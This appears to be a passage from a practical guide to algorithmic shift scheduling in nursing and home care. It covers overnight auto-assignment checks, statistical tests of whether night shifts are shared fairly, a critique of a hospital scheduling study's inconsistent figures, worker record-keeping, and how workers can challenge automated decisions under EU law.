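An agency could still have good reason to want such a product. If an aide cancels at 2 am and nobody notices until 8, a client who needs help getting out of bed at 7 is left there. But at 2 am only the software is available to recognise a case that isn't straightforward. ShiftCare's description of its night-time allocation lists skills, location, availability and cost. Its article on scheduling also mentions client and caregiver preferences and keeping the same caregiver. A buyer should ask whether the night-time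 function uses these factors too.

The coordinator can decide in advance how the software should handle each client by sorting clients into three groups during the day. For some, the software may assign any qualified worker. For others, it may choose only from a shortlist of people the coordinator has approved for that client. For a few, such as a client who becomes violent with strangers or needs a ventilator, it should assign nobody and ring the person on call. New clients belong in the last group until somebody has assessed them.

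| When | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| During the day | The client's group and shortlist are up to date | The client moves to the on-call group |
| Before the offer | Valid qualifications, enough rest, and a journey the worker can make at that hour | The software skips that worker |
| Before assignment | The worker has seen the care plan and replied yes | The shift stays open |
| At a set time, such as 5 am | Somebody has accepted | The software rings the person on call |
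| Before the visit | A coordinator has read the assignment and told the client who is coming | The coordinator changes it or goes with a second person |
| After the visit | The client and the worker have each said how it went | The coordinator updates the shortlist |

The 5 am deadline matters because aides often turn down offers. If each aide has a 20 per cent chance of accepting, the software has to contact five people on average to fill the shift. About one time in nine, the first ten will all refuse, and the software may have woken all of them. Caribou says it messages the caregivers most likely to accept. If that raises the chance to 50 per cent, two contacts are enough on average, but the people who usually accept will get the calls night after night. The agency should let staff switch off night-time offers without losing daytime ones, and count how many calls each person receives between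 10 pm and 6 am.

The rest check needs care too. An aide who finished an evening visit at 11 pm and accepts a 7 am visit has a quick return, and the phone call also interrupts her sleep. If she also works for another agency or through an app, the software won't have a record of those hours. Someone has to ask her about them, and the offer can include the question.

A parallel trial can also show how many clients need a shortlist. Each morning the coordinator marks the product's overnight choices as acceptable or not and writes down why. If the coordinator usually rejects choices for reasons that only a coordinator would know, the agency should keep more clients on shortlists. The coordinator keeps checking each morning after the product goes live, because someone who starts at 6 can still change a visit due at 7.30.

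Checking how a visit went requires asking the client as well as the worker. Caribou's automated check-in goes to the caregiver, who depends on the same system for next week's shifts and so may report that everything went well even if it didn't. *Making the Right Match* (2025), PHI's outside evaluation of Carina, a non-profit service that matches home care workers with clients in Washington State, drew on more than 25,000 in-app survey responses and on surveys and interviews with nearly 600 caregivers and clients. A small agency can have someone call the client the first time a new worker visits.

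## Testing whether shifts are shared fairly over time

A home care aide who keeps getting the most distant client, or a nurse who keeps getting the extra night, can't prove much from one roster, because someone has to do the work and there is often a good reason for any single choice. On the six-nurse ward, nurse A worked the third night in all three example weeks. If one of the three qualified nurses were picked at random each week, the same nurse would get that night three weeks in a row one time in nine, so the head nurse could reasonably attribute this to luck. The chance of the same nurse getting it six weeks in a row would be one in 243.

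### What to count

A ward must first decide which burdens to share, because a nurse who works few nights may work many weekends. Each burden also needs its own basis for comparison.

| Burden | What to count | Compare with | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights | Night shifts | Contract hours of everyone who may work nights | Staff who asked for nights |
| Weekends | Weekends with at least one shift | Weekends when the nurse wasn't on leave | Counting shifts, since one shift can spoil a weekend as much as two |
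| Refused requests | Requests the roster didn't grant | Requests the nurse made | Staff who have stopped asking |
| Short-notice changes | Changes the employer made in the last seven days before a shift | Shifts on the roster | Changes the nurse wanted |

It helps to count nights twice, once from the published roster and once from the shifts people worked. The published roster shows how the system and the head nurse divided the nights among the nurses. The worked shifts include later swaps, so they show whether some nurses regularly end up with nights that colleagues have given away.

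A nurse's equal share of night shifts depends on their contract hours. Suppose 20 nurses, 12 full-time and eight half-time, share 100 nights a month. Together they fill 16 full-time posts, so an equal share is 6.25 nights for a full-time nurse and about 3.1 for a half-time one. Eight nights would be slightly above a full-time nurse's share but far above a half-time nurse's.

Comparisons need more care when a shift requires a qualification. On the six-nurse ward, only A, B and C may take charge at night, so comparing A with D would make the optimiser look unfair when the cause is D's lack of training. Comparing A only with B and C shows whether the roster shares the nights evenly among those who can work them. This comparison doesn't show whether the ward keeps offering the training to the same people, so the ward should also check who gets the chance to qualify.

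### Equality, need and seniority

An equal share is only one standard of fairness. A ward can also give fewer nights to people with a stronger need to be at home, or let long-serving staff choose their shifts first. The table shows how each standard could divide 100 nights among 20 full-time nurses.

| Standard | Nights a month |
|---|---|
| Equality | 5 for everyone |
| Need | 2 for each of two single parents, and 5.3 for each of the other 18 nurses |
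| Seniority | 8 for each of the five newest nurses, and 4 for each of the other 15 |

Helping the two parents means each colleague works one extra night shift every three months. The seniority rule gives a new nurse twice as many night shifts as anyone else.

Healthcare workers seem to favour scheduling based on equality in general and on need in particular cases. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, asked 51 of them, nearly all in Germany, what fairness in shift scheduling meant to them. Twenty-five described only equality, 11 only need, and 11 both. The other four answers didn't fit any category.

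The same people then read 18 short scenarios in which they and a colleague both wanted a day off and only one could have it. Each person's reason was based on need (a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding), equality (few recent wishes granted or few weekends off) or past effort (standing in for sick colleagues or working exhausting shifts). Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7.

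| Argument | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past effort | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Need did better on both counts, but both needs in the scenarios were substantial. In an earlier interview, one nurse said that a doctor's appointment should count for more than a trip to the hairdresser, and the scenarios didn't test anything that minor. People may also judge an imagined wedding more generously than a real one that means they have to work on a Saturday.

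Uhde and colleagues did not test seniority, which differs from past effort. A new nurse who often covers for sick colleagues would do well under a rule that rewards effort but badly under one that rewards length of service. Seniority is practical because anyone can check it and nobody has to disclose a private reason. But new staff carry the burden for years and may leave before their turn comes.

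Sharing shifts according to need has a different drawback, because colleagues can assume that someone without children has no needs. One young nurse said in the interviews that she had been told she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations. She objected less to the shifts than to the assumption that she was always available.

Uhde and colleagues suggest combining the standards. Software would keep wishes granted and free weekends roughly equal, and two people whose wishes clash would compare their needs to decide who gets the shift they want. If they couldn't agree, they could draw lots, so nobody would have to decide how much a refusal three months ago should count compared with one five years ago. Participants rated joint decisions as fairer than decisions by the system (4.84 against 4.33), but that gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is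 much weaker evidence than the ranking of the arguments.

A ward should write down its standard of fairness before it counts shifts. Eight nights for a new nurse need an explanation if the ward has promised equal shares, but they are the intended result if it has openly chosen to assign shifts by seniority. Any dispute would then be about the seniority rule itself.

### Eight nights in a month and 48 in six

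Suppose a ward has 20 full-time nurses, all allowed to work nights, and has promised them equal shares. One nurse gets eight of the 100 night shifts in a month, when an equal share is five. If each night shift went to a nurse picked at random, the chance of her getting exactly *k* of them would be C(100, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* shifts from 100. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 8 to 100 gives her about a 13 per cent chance of getting eight or more.

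The evidence gets stronger if she has 8 per cent of the nights month after month.

| Period | Nights on the ward | Her nights | Chance of at least that many | Nurses out of 20 expected to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 8 | 13% | 2.6 |
| 2 months | 200 | 16 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 3 months | 300 | 24 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 600 | 48 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The last column matters because people usually notice the nurse with the most nights and then ask how unlikely her total is. In a single month, two or three of the 20 nurses would have eight or more nights by chance. Over six months, a total of 48 would be surprising even for the nurse with the most. But in a hospital with 14 such wards, chance would produce a nurse with 48 or more about once every year and a half.

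Contract hours affect these figures considerably. If night shifts are assigned at random in proportion to hours on the ward with 12 full-time and eight half-time nurses, a full-time nurse has a 29 per cent chance of working eight or more nights in a month, compared with 1.3 per cent for a half-time nurse.

Unfairness to a group can show up sooner than unfairness to one nurse. Suppose each of the five newest nurses has eight nights in the same month. None of them could prove much alone, but together they have 40 of the 100 nights, when an equal share would be 25. If nights were assigned at random, the chance of the group getting at least 40 would be less than one in a thousand. This test is valid only if the ward chose the group before looking at the counts, because anyone who checks enough groups will eventually find one with too many nights by chance.

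### Why random sharing is only a yardstick

An optimiser that keeps running totals should share night shifts much more equally than chance would. After six months, it should be able to keep each of the 20 nurses within a night or two of 30, apart from those with leave or special arrangements. Random sharing would give a particular nurse 36 or more nights about 15 per cent of the time. A total of 36 therefore passes the random test easily, but it is still a good reason to ask why the optimiser did so badly.

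The random test can also raise a false alarm, because nights usually come in runs. Suppose the ward always assigns four nights in a row to the same nurse. Six months then contain 150 runs instead of 600 separate nights, and a nurse reaches 48 nights with 12 runs. The chance of that is about 7 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for runs of two and 0.1 per cent for nights assigned separately. The chance that the five newest nurses get 40 of the month's 100 nights also rises to about 7 per cent with runs of four. A ward can largely correct for this by counting runs instead of nights.

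Even if correct, a figure of one in a thousand is the chance of such a total if nights were assigned at random, not the chance that the roster was fair. The nurse may have asked for nights because they pay more, or agreed to them in exchange for free weekends. An unlikely total is therefore a reason to check her requests, swaps and qualifications, and to compare her with colleagues in a similar position. If none of this explains the total, the head nurse can lower her share in the next rosters without first proving who or what caused the imbalance.

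### The Taiwanese hospital study

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports a test of this kind in eight departments of the 671-bed Fu Jen Catholic University Hospital. Staff made the rosters by hand from January to June 2023 and with the new system from July to December. Of 162 eligible nurses, 156 took part in both halves of the year: 42 with less than three years' experience, 78 with three to ten, and 36 with more than ten. No comparison group kept the manual method.

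The system first predicts each nurse's capacity for work from 18 inputs. An integer program then enforces the hard constraints, and a second search looks for rosters that meet more requests and spread hours, nights and weekends more evenly. Four nurse managers and two informatics specialists agreed on the weights and gave the largest to an even workload. An oversight committee reviewed fairness alerts every month.

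| Measure | By hand | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling time per month | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| Preferences granted | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Coefficient of variation of workload | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Nurses' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Nurses' rating of fairness, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Novices' share of recorded night shifts | 42.1% | 27.4% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. If nurses averaged 20 shifts a month, a fall in the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.09 would cut the standard deviation from 3.6 shifts to 1.8. Coefficients are comparable only over periods of equal length. In the example of 100 nights assigned at random each month, the coefficient for nights is about 0.44 after one month and 0.18 after six, even though the method of assignment stays the same.

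The study compares novices with the whole staff using a disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate of an outcome divided by a comparison rate. Under manual scheduling, novices were 26.9 per cent of the nurses but worked 42.1 per cent of the recorded nights, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio was 1.02 with the system. The ratios for weekend shifts, overtime and consecutive nights also fell, from 1.35–1.43 to 1.01–1.04.

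A ratio of 1.56 understates the gap between novices and their colleagues because the comparison group includes the novices. The 42 novices worked 69 of the 164 recorded nights, or 1.64 each. The other 114 nurses worked 95, or 0.83 each. On average, each novice therefore worked 1.97 times as many nights as each of the other nurses. With the system, this ratio also falls to 1.02, so the choice of comparison group matters most when shares are unequal. Neither ratio accounts for contract hours.

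Before the system, novices worked 69 of the 164 nights. Random sharing would have given them about 44, and 69 is more than four standard deviations above that, so luck can't plausibly explain the imbalance if the counts are right and the nights were independent. Experienced nurses also had more of their preferences granted, 76.2 per cent against 68.4 per cent for novices. With the system, every experience group had at least 87 per cent granted.

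The research team then reran the optimiser with seven sets of weights. Novices' ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 throughout, which the study presents as a structural guarantee against bias. But the coefficient of variation ranged from 0.07 to 0.15, so the workload was about twice as uneven between individuals under some weights as under others. A ward needs to check both group and individual shares, because novices as a group can have their proper share while one novice has far too many nights and another has hardly any.

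The tests also covered only experience, so the published results don't show whether part-time nurses, parents or staff from a particular department had more than their share.

Eighty-two of the 156 nurses regularly looked at the system's SHAP explanations. In a survey, 122 said the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, so at least 40 of them weren't regular users. One manager said complaints had fallen because she could show people the explanation when they questioned a shift. Nobody tested whether nurses understood the explanations, a limitation acknowledged in the study. Complaints could have fallen because the rosters were fairer or because the explanations were hard to argue with.

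The trial lasted only six months at one hospital, and other changes during 2023 could have contributed to the gains. The study did not measure effects on patients.

### Figures that don't fit together

Several of the published counts are hard to believe. Novices reportedly had exactly 69 night shifts, 69 weekend shifts, 69 overtime shifts and 69 consecutive-night events under manual scheduling, and exactly 49 of each with the system. The totals for all nurses differ between most of these categories, so the novices' counts should differ too. The phrase "69 out of 156 novice nurses" also appears in the article's discussion, although the hospital had only 42 novices. The 69 may be a count of something else that was put in the wrong table.

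The totals are also a problem. The table lists 164 night shifts for the first half of 2023, which had 181 nights. That is less than one nurse a night for all eight departments together, while just one nurse per night in each department would have made 1,448 shifts. The counts could come from a sample, but the article doesn't describe one. The table also lists 190 consecutive-night events, which is impossible if both counts cover the same rosters, because each event requires at least two night shifts.

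The study reports full compliance with the hard constraints, but its results also show an average of 1.3 constraint violations per roster, down from 12.7. That is about 62 violations across the 48 rosters, and the average includes 0.7 breaches of rest periods per roster. Later edits could have caused these violations, or the count may include rules that the optimiser didn't treat as hard constraints. A hospital can't tell from the article which explanation is right, so it can't know whether to fix the software or recheck its rosters after editing.

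Smaller inconsistencies in the study support the same conclusion. The share of preferences granted under the chosen weights is 88.1 per cent in one table and 84.6 per cent in another. The upper limit for an acceptable ratio is 1.20 in some places and 1.25 in others, though none of the reported ratios falls between the two. The study also reports that one alternative set of weights passed the test for being no worse than the chosen set. That test required a difference of less than 5 percentage points in preferences granted, but the actual difference was 5.3 points.

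The claim that novices had worked too many nights is plausible, and an optimiser that penalises uneven totals should reduce such a gap. But the ratios of 1.56 and 1.02 aren't reliable benchmarks until the team explains the counts. A table with one row per nurse, giving contract hours and the number of nights, weekends and refused requests in each half of the year, would answer most of the questions. Any hospital running this test can produce the same table from its own rostering system.

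### What workers can find out from their own records

Nurses who don't get such a table can still run part of the test. If their ward displays the full roster, they can keep one copy a month, and six copies show enough of everyone's published nights for the calculation above. A nurse whose app shows only her own shifts knows that she worked 48 nights, but not whether her colleagues worked 30 or 50. She needs at least the ward's total night shifts and the number of nurses who share them.

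Her own notes are most useful for what the roster leaves out. For each change, she can write down the old and new shifts, the date she heard about it and who asked for it. For each request, she can note when she made it and what answer she got. Writing this down at the time helps, because after six months people tend to remember refusals better than approvals.

Gig workers outside care already do something similar. De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, interviewed workers about "sousveillance", which means keeping watch on those in charge. Every participant had monitored a platform or its clients in some way, but they worried about the time it took, privacy, and breaking the platforms' rules. A nurse has similar worries if her employer forbids photographs of the roster, so she can check the policy or copy down only dates and shift types.

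### A trial of record-keeping in home care

Home care workers find it harder to check whether shifts are shared fairly, because they rarely meet and each sees only her own visits. In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) tried out a phone app with workers in New York State for four to eight weeks. The app tracked workers' location and let them keep a daily journal and upload timesheets and payslips. The study draws on 11 workers and 15 advocates, most of them union-affiliated organisers.

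The records did reveal some problems. In 138 journal entries, workers mentioned paying a bus or taxi fare 36 times and arriving early or leaving late 19 times. In one worker's documents, the time the app tracked, the time her employer recorded and the time she was paid for differed by roughly half an hour. While uploading her payslips, before anyone had analysed them, another worker noticed that her holiday overtime was missing.

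Keeping complete records was much harder. The team reminded workers every week to upload timesheets or payslips, but only a few uploaded any timesheets, and only while a researcher was guiding them. The location data regularly showed one worker's visits as later and shorter than they were, possibly because of a poor connection. The team then had to ask workers for their hours, which the tracking was supposed to avoid. Participants received gift cards for sharing their data, and one organiser described these workers as more committed than most, so an unpaid project would probably collect less data.

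Several workers were happy for their agencies to see what the job involved, though the advocates had expected them to want to keep their data from employers. They were more protective of their clients' privacy. One turned off location tracking because it could reveal a client's address. Another feared that a record of extra help could get someone fired, since agencies had told workers not to do extra things for clients.

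The 11 workers had eight different employers, which is the main limitation for testing fair sharing. Their records could show unpaid time, but not whether one agency gave some aides all the good hours. One organiser thought representing the region would require data from hundreds of workers. A test within a single agency could use fewer workers, provided they work in the same area and the agency discloses how many visits or hours it had to assign.

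### Pooling records on a ward

Suppose that 12 of the 20 nurses on a ward pool their records and find that they worked 72 of the month's 100 nights. They averaged six nights each, while the other eight nurses worked 28 nights, or 3.5 each. Nurses with many nights are the most likely to join such a project. If that is why these 12 joined, the gap is weak evidence that nights are shared unfairly over time, because even a fair schedule can give some nurses more nights than others in a single month.

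The group can avoid this problem by using the first month only to decide what to test. It then writes down the question, the period and the method, and counts only the rosters issued afterwards. If the same 12 nurses still average six nights while the others average 3.5, the way those 12 were chosen no longer explains the difference. The same rule applies to a single nurse whose high total prompted the discussion.

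For this test, the group needs only a code for each nurse, her contract hours, whether she may work nights, and the date and type of each shift. It doesn't need reasons for requests, health details or anything about patients. One person whom everyone trusts, such as a union representative, can keep the list that links codes to names and delete it at the end. Codes offer only weak protection on a ward of 20, where colleagues will soon recognise the one nurse who never works on Tuesdays. Nurses should know this before they join, and the group should share totals instead of individual rows.

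Even a small project in which 12 nurses each spend ten minutes a month on their records would take 12 hours over six months, before anyone counts the night shifts. *Gig2Gether* (2025), on data-sharing among gig workers, points out that few existing tools fit into people's daily work. It also criticises a pay calculator for delivery workers for collecting only wage figures. A count of night shifts has the same weakness, so it helps to leave room for a short comment, such as "agreed to this swap because nobody else would".

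### Asking the employer for the data

The rostering system already contains all 600 nights, so the quickest way to test fairness is for the employer to publish the totals. If the employer refuses, workers may have a legal right to the data it holds about them. The most thorough example of a group using that right comes from ride-hailing.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, had requested the data on the drivers' behalf. The team wanted to know what happened after Uber stopped taking a fixed share of each fare in 2023 and began to vary prices and pay from trip to trip.

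Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company had said. But its median share was 29 per cent, and on some trips it took half the fare or more. Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three earned less per hour and 21 earned more. No driver could have seen this pattern from one account, and the company's average didn't show it. On a ward, the average number of night shifts can likewise fail to show that some staff work more nights than others.

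Binns and colleagues also found that the two groups had similar pay before the change and then diverged, but they had sorted drivers by whether their pay went up or down, so the groups were almost bound to separate. The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The study therefore can't show how much of the fall in pay the new pricing caused.

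Each data request produced 40 to 45 files, and no trip number linked a payment to a journey, so the researchers had to match them by time. The meaning of one field changed in February 2022, which left a one-year gap in the figures on Uber's share. Getting the files often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. To protect drivers, staff first processed the data on a dedicated laptop in the organisation's office, and the researchers received it without names.

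A care worker who makes such a request should ask for the shifts she was offered, the shifts she worked, and the dates of requests, refusals and changes. Her file will normally cover only her, so she still needs colleagues to make the same request or the employer to provide a total. *FairFare* (2025), which describes another project that pools ride-hailing data, warns that audits like these can burden the workers who supply the data without leading to any change. Its researchers worked with labour organisers from the start and presented the results in a form the organisers could use to draft transparency laws. Similarly, nurses on a ward could agree with the head nurse, before anyone starts counting, what will happen to the next roster if one nurse turns out to have 48 nights.

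## Challenging an assignment

A nurse who has just been refused leave for one weekend needs an answer before that weekend. Legal deadlines are often too long to save a particular day off, so she should start by asking the person who can change the roster. If she suspects that she gets too many night shifts, the challenge is less urgent and she can spend six months collecting evidence.

### From a complaint to a review

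The worker should begin by saving the roster or shift offer, her original request and any reply, and noting when she first saw the assignment. Some apps overwrite old versions. If the shift looks unsafe, for example because an aide would have to lift a client alone, she should phone someone immediately. Otherwise it is usually wiser to object in writing and plan to work the shift while the challenge is open, because refusing a rostered shift can lead to disciplinary action.

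She then asks which of her records the system used and which rule or penalty led to the result. She also needs a contrastive explanation, which shows what would have changed the result. If a different date in her file would have given her the weekend, she can ask for a correction. If only a different penalty weight would have, her dispute is with the ward's policy, and her colleagues may want to join it.

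Human review means that a person with the power to change the decision reconsiders it. Ideally, that person did not approve the original roster. The reviewer should hear the worker's account before deciding, since the worker may know a relevant fact that no one else does.

If a worker is not satisfied with the answer, her next step depends on the complaint. She can file a grievance over a broken contract term or ward policy, but a union is better placed to challenge a rule that affects many people. A data protection regulator can deal with missing data or a missing explanation, while claims of discrimination or unpaid wages may have to go to a court or tribunal. Legal deadlines may keep running during an internal grievance, so she should ask a union or legal adviser about them early.

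The manager's answer should give the recorded facts, the rule applied, the best alternative and its drawbacks, and the name of the person who reviewed the decision. It should also say what will happen next and by when. A reply such as "The system could not accommodate your request due to operational needs" omits all of this information.

### A refused weekend

Suppose nurse E on the six-nurse ward asks for the weekend of 6 and 7 March off. The ward gives a refused request a penalty of 10 points a day if the nurse made it by 8 January and 2 points if it was late. When the roster comes out on 22 January, E has a day shift on both days. She writes to the head nurse:

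> In the attached email of 4 January, I asked you for 6 and 7 March off. The roster has me working both days. Please could you tell me what date the system has for my request, and which rule led to the refusal? Would any permitted roster have given me the weekend off, and if so, how did it compare with this one? Could someone who didn't approve the roster review the decision? Could you reply by 5 February, so that there is still time to change the roster?

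The matron, who is senior to the head nurse, replies on 29 January:

> You asked in time, but we didn't enter your request until 11 January, so the software treated it as late. I'm sorry. B and C have approved leave that weekend and A is working both nights, which leaves you and two others for two day shifts each day. One of them had made no request, and the other had asked for the same two days off as you. The software gave a penalty of 4 points for refusing you and 20 for refusing your colleague. With the correct date, the penalty is 20 whether we refuse you, refuse your colleague or give you one day each. Our written rule for ties favours the person with fewer free weekends in the last eight. You have had two and your colleague has had four, so you should have got the weekend. We have already told your colleague that those days are free, and I won't take them back without agreement. I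 have asked for a temporary nurse to cover your shifts. If we haven't found one by 12 February, I'll meet you both to agree what to do. I have the authority to change the roster and did not approve the original. We are also checking the other requests entered that week. If you disagree with this answer, you can raise a grievance, and your union representative can help.

The matron could easily have missed the tie. If she had only corrected the date and rerun the optimiser, it might have produced the same roster, and she could have wrongly told E that the late entry made no difference. She had to compare the alternatives' totals to find the tie, as in the earlier example of A's Saturday night.

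The reply leaves out the colleague's reason for wanting the weekend, which E doesn't need in order to check the calculation.

### Access to data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. E could use this right to get the entry dated 11 January even though a head nurse approved the roster, because the right doesn't depend on how the decision was made. The employer normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. With a roster published six weeks ahead, the data could arrive after the weekend, so she should make the informal request first or send both together.

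Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

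A ward roster may fall outside this article because a head nurse approves it, but the approval has to be more than a formality. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites European guidance that requires the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A log in which a manager regularly approved 840 cells within 20 seconds would be good evidence that nobody really reviewed them.

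The effect on the worker also has to be significant. A home care aide paid by the visit who loses half her hours has a stronger case than a salaried nurse who is refused one Saturday off. A nurse who is refused every Saturday off for a year is somewhere in between.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice may help workers, although both concerned credit checks. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A care worker could argue the same about a ranking that a coordinator almost always follows. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. An organisation may be able to explain a decision by describing how different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to what E asked for.

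### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to app-based work in three rulings on 4 April 2023. Ride-hailing drivers, mostly from the UK, wanted their data and an explanation of how Uber and Ola matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled the data from the Netherlands, as their union, ADCU, explains in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, which covers the earlier rulings of 2021.

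One of the appeals involved drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four such drivers. Three received messages that didn't specify what they had allegedly done, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

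Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the court also treated the allocation of rides as automated decision-making. This is the part of the ruling closest to shift matching. In 2021 the lower court had decided that Uber's matching system did not affect drivers significantly enough to count. But it had ruled for one Ola driver over an automatic deduction from earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first Dutch judgment to require an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision.

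In Metikoš's account of the appeal, the companies had to disclose the factors they used and the weight of each "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. For an aide on a shift app, an equivalent disclosure might be that price counts for twice as much as distance. That would help her, but to find out why she lost a particular shift, she would still need her own figures and the result for that shift.

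After the 2021 rulings, ADCU complained that drivers had to show a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation, although the company held the evidence. The appeal court held that the right to an explanation of a decision's logic applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš disagrees and points to a 2020 decision by Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for this kind of explanation even though the process was not fully automated. A worker's chances of getting an explanation may therefore depend on the country.

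Workers can look for evidence in the company's own privacy policy. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case quotes a policy that described automated decision-making without human intervention. A care worker can check her agency's policy for similar wording before asking the agency questions.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case, the court gave Uber one month to hand over the data or face a penalty, and ruled that a PDF did not count as a machine-readable format. The court refused one driver's request. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

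### Deliveroo and Foodinho in Italy

Italian cases about food delivery are closer to rostering, because riders competed for shifts. Deliveroo let its riders book the following week's sessions on Mondays at 11 am, 3 pm or 5 pm. Riders with better scores could book earlier, when more sessions were free. The scores depended partly on "reliability", and a rider lost points by missing a booked session or cancelling it less than 24 hours ahead.

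Three local trade unions took Deliveroo to court, and on 31 December 2020 the Bologna tribunal ruled that the system discriminated indirectly because it treated a rider who was ill or on strike the same as one who simply didn't turn up. Under Italian discrimination law, the unions could present facts that made discrimination plausible without obtaining the algorithm, and Deliveroo then had to prove that there was none. The tribunal held it against Deliveroo that the company did not explain in detail how the scores worked. It awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. The company had already stopped using the booking system that November.

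The same fault could easily occur in care. If shift-matching software ranks aides by how often they cancel and doesn't record why, it will rank an aide who stayed home with an infection below one who came to work ill.

Foodinho, an Italian delivery company owned by Glovo, used an "excellence score" to give some riders earlier access to shifts. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million because it had not properly told riders how the system worked, checked that the results were accurate, or given riders a way to obtain human intervention and contest decisions. The authority ordered Foodinho to correct these failures and to check the system for errors and discrimination. Foodinho challenged the fine in court.

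In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in a case covering more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the company sent an automatic message closing his account. The authority again found that the company made automated decisions without the required safeguards. It also found that the app sent riders' location data to other companies even when the riders were off work. The authority ordered changes to the system and banned the use of facial recognition to identify riders.

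| Case | What workers had to prove | What the company had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo, Bologna, 2020 | Facts suggesting that the ranking put some riders at a disadvantage | Enough to rebut the claim, which it failed to provide | €50,000 and publication of the ruling |
| Uber and Ola, Amsterdam, 2023 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, to get the logic | Personal data, and the factors in decisions with their weights | Disclosure orders, later enforced by penalties against Uber |
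| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 and 2024 | Nothing in court, because the regulator investigated | Clear information for riders on how the system worked | Fines of €2.6 million and €5 million, and orders to change it |

A regulator's investigation suits workers who can't get the evidence themselves, although they have little control over its timing. The Deliveroo case was easier to prove than many because the company had told riders how they lost points.

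None of these cases involved a nurse or home care aide, so a care worker has to argue that the same principles apply. In a well-known Arkansas case, disabled clients challenged software that had cut their home care hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the software's use in 2017 because the state had not properly announced the change. Aides can also lose work through such cuts, but the ruling did not give them a right to challenge a shift.

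### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive removes one of the obstacles the Uber and Ola drivers faced. Its text, published on EUR-Lex, requires platforms to explain decisions that an automated system took or *supported*, so workers keep their right to an explanation even when a coordinator clicks "approve" on the software's choice.

The directive applies only to digital labour platforms, which provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. Organising people's paid work must be an essential part of the service, and the platform must use automated monitoring or decision-making. A hospital that rosters its own staff usually won't be covered, but an app that sends aides to clients is much more likely to be. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists health and care work among the kinds of work the directive covers.

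Home care agencies are harder to classify. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the usual gig economy could be covered if they provide services through apps and use automated systems to organise work. An agency that takes bookings by app and uses software to match aides with clients should get legal advice. A website that only displays carers' profiles is probably not covered.

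Self-employed workers also get the directive's rights to information and human oversight. But the rights to an explanation and a review don't apply to anyone who counts as a "business user" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. This may exclude a self-employed carer who sells her services directly to families through a marketplace. She would then have to use that regulation's complaint rules instead.

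| What the worker can get | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A written summary of the systems that affect her, including their main parameters and relative importance | Her first working day, before relevant changes, and whenever she asks |
| An oral or written explanation of a decision, and a contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for closing or restricting her account or refusing to pay her | The day the decision takes effect, at the latest |
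| A written reply to a request for review | Two weeks from receipt of the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringed her rights | Two weeks from the decision |

The last two deadlines start on different days. Suppose software leaves an aide out of a block of shifts on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but if the decision infringed her rights, the platform should have corrected it by 15 March. Asking at once gives the platform time to find the mistake before the correction is due. If the platform can no longer correct the decision, perhaps because someone else has already worked the shifts, it has to offer compensation.

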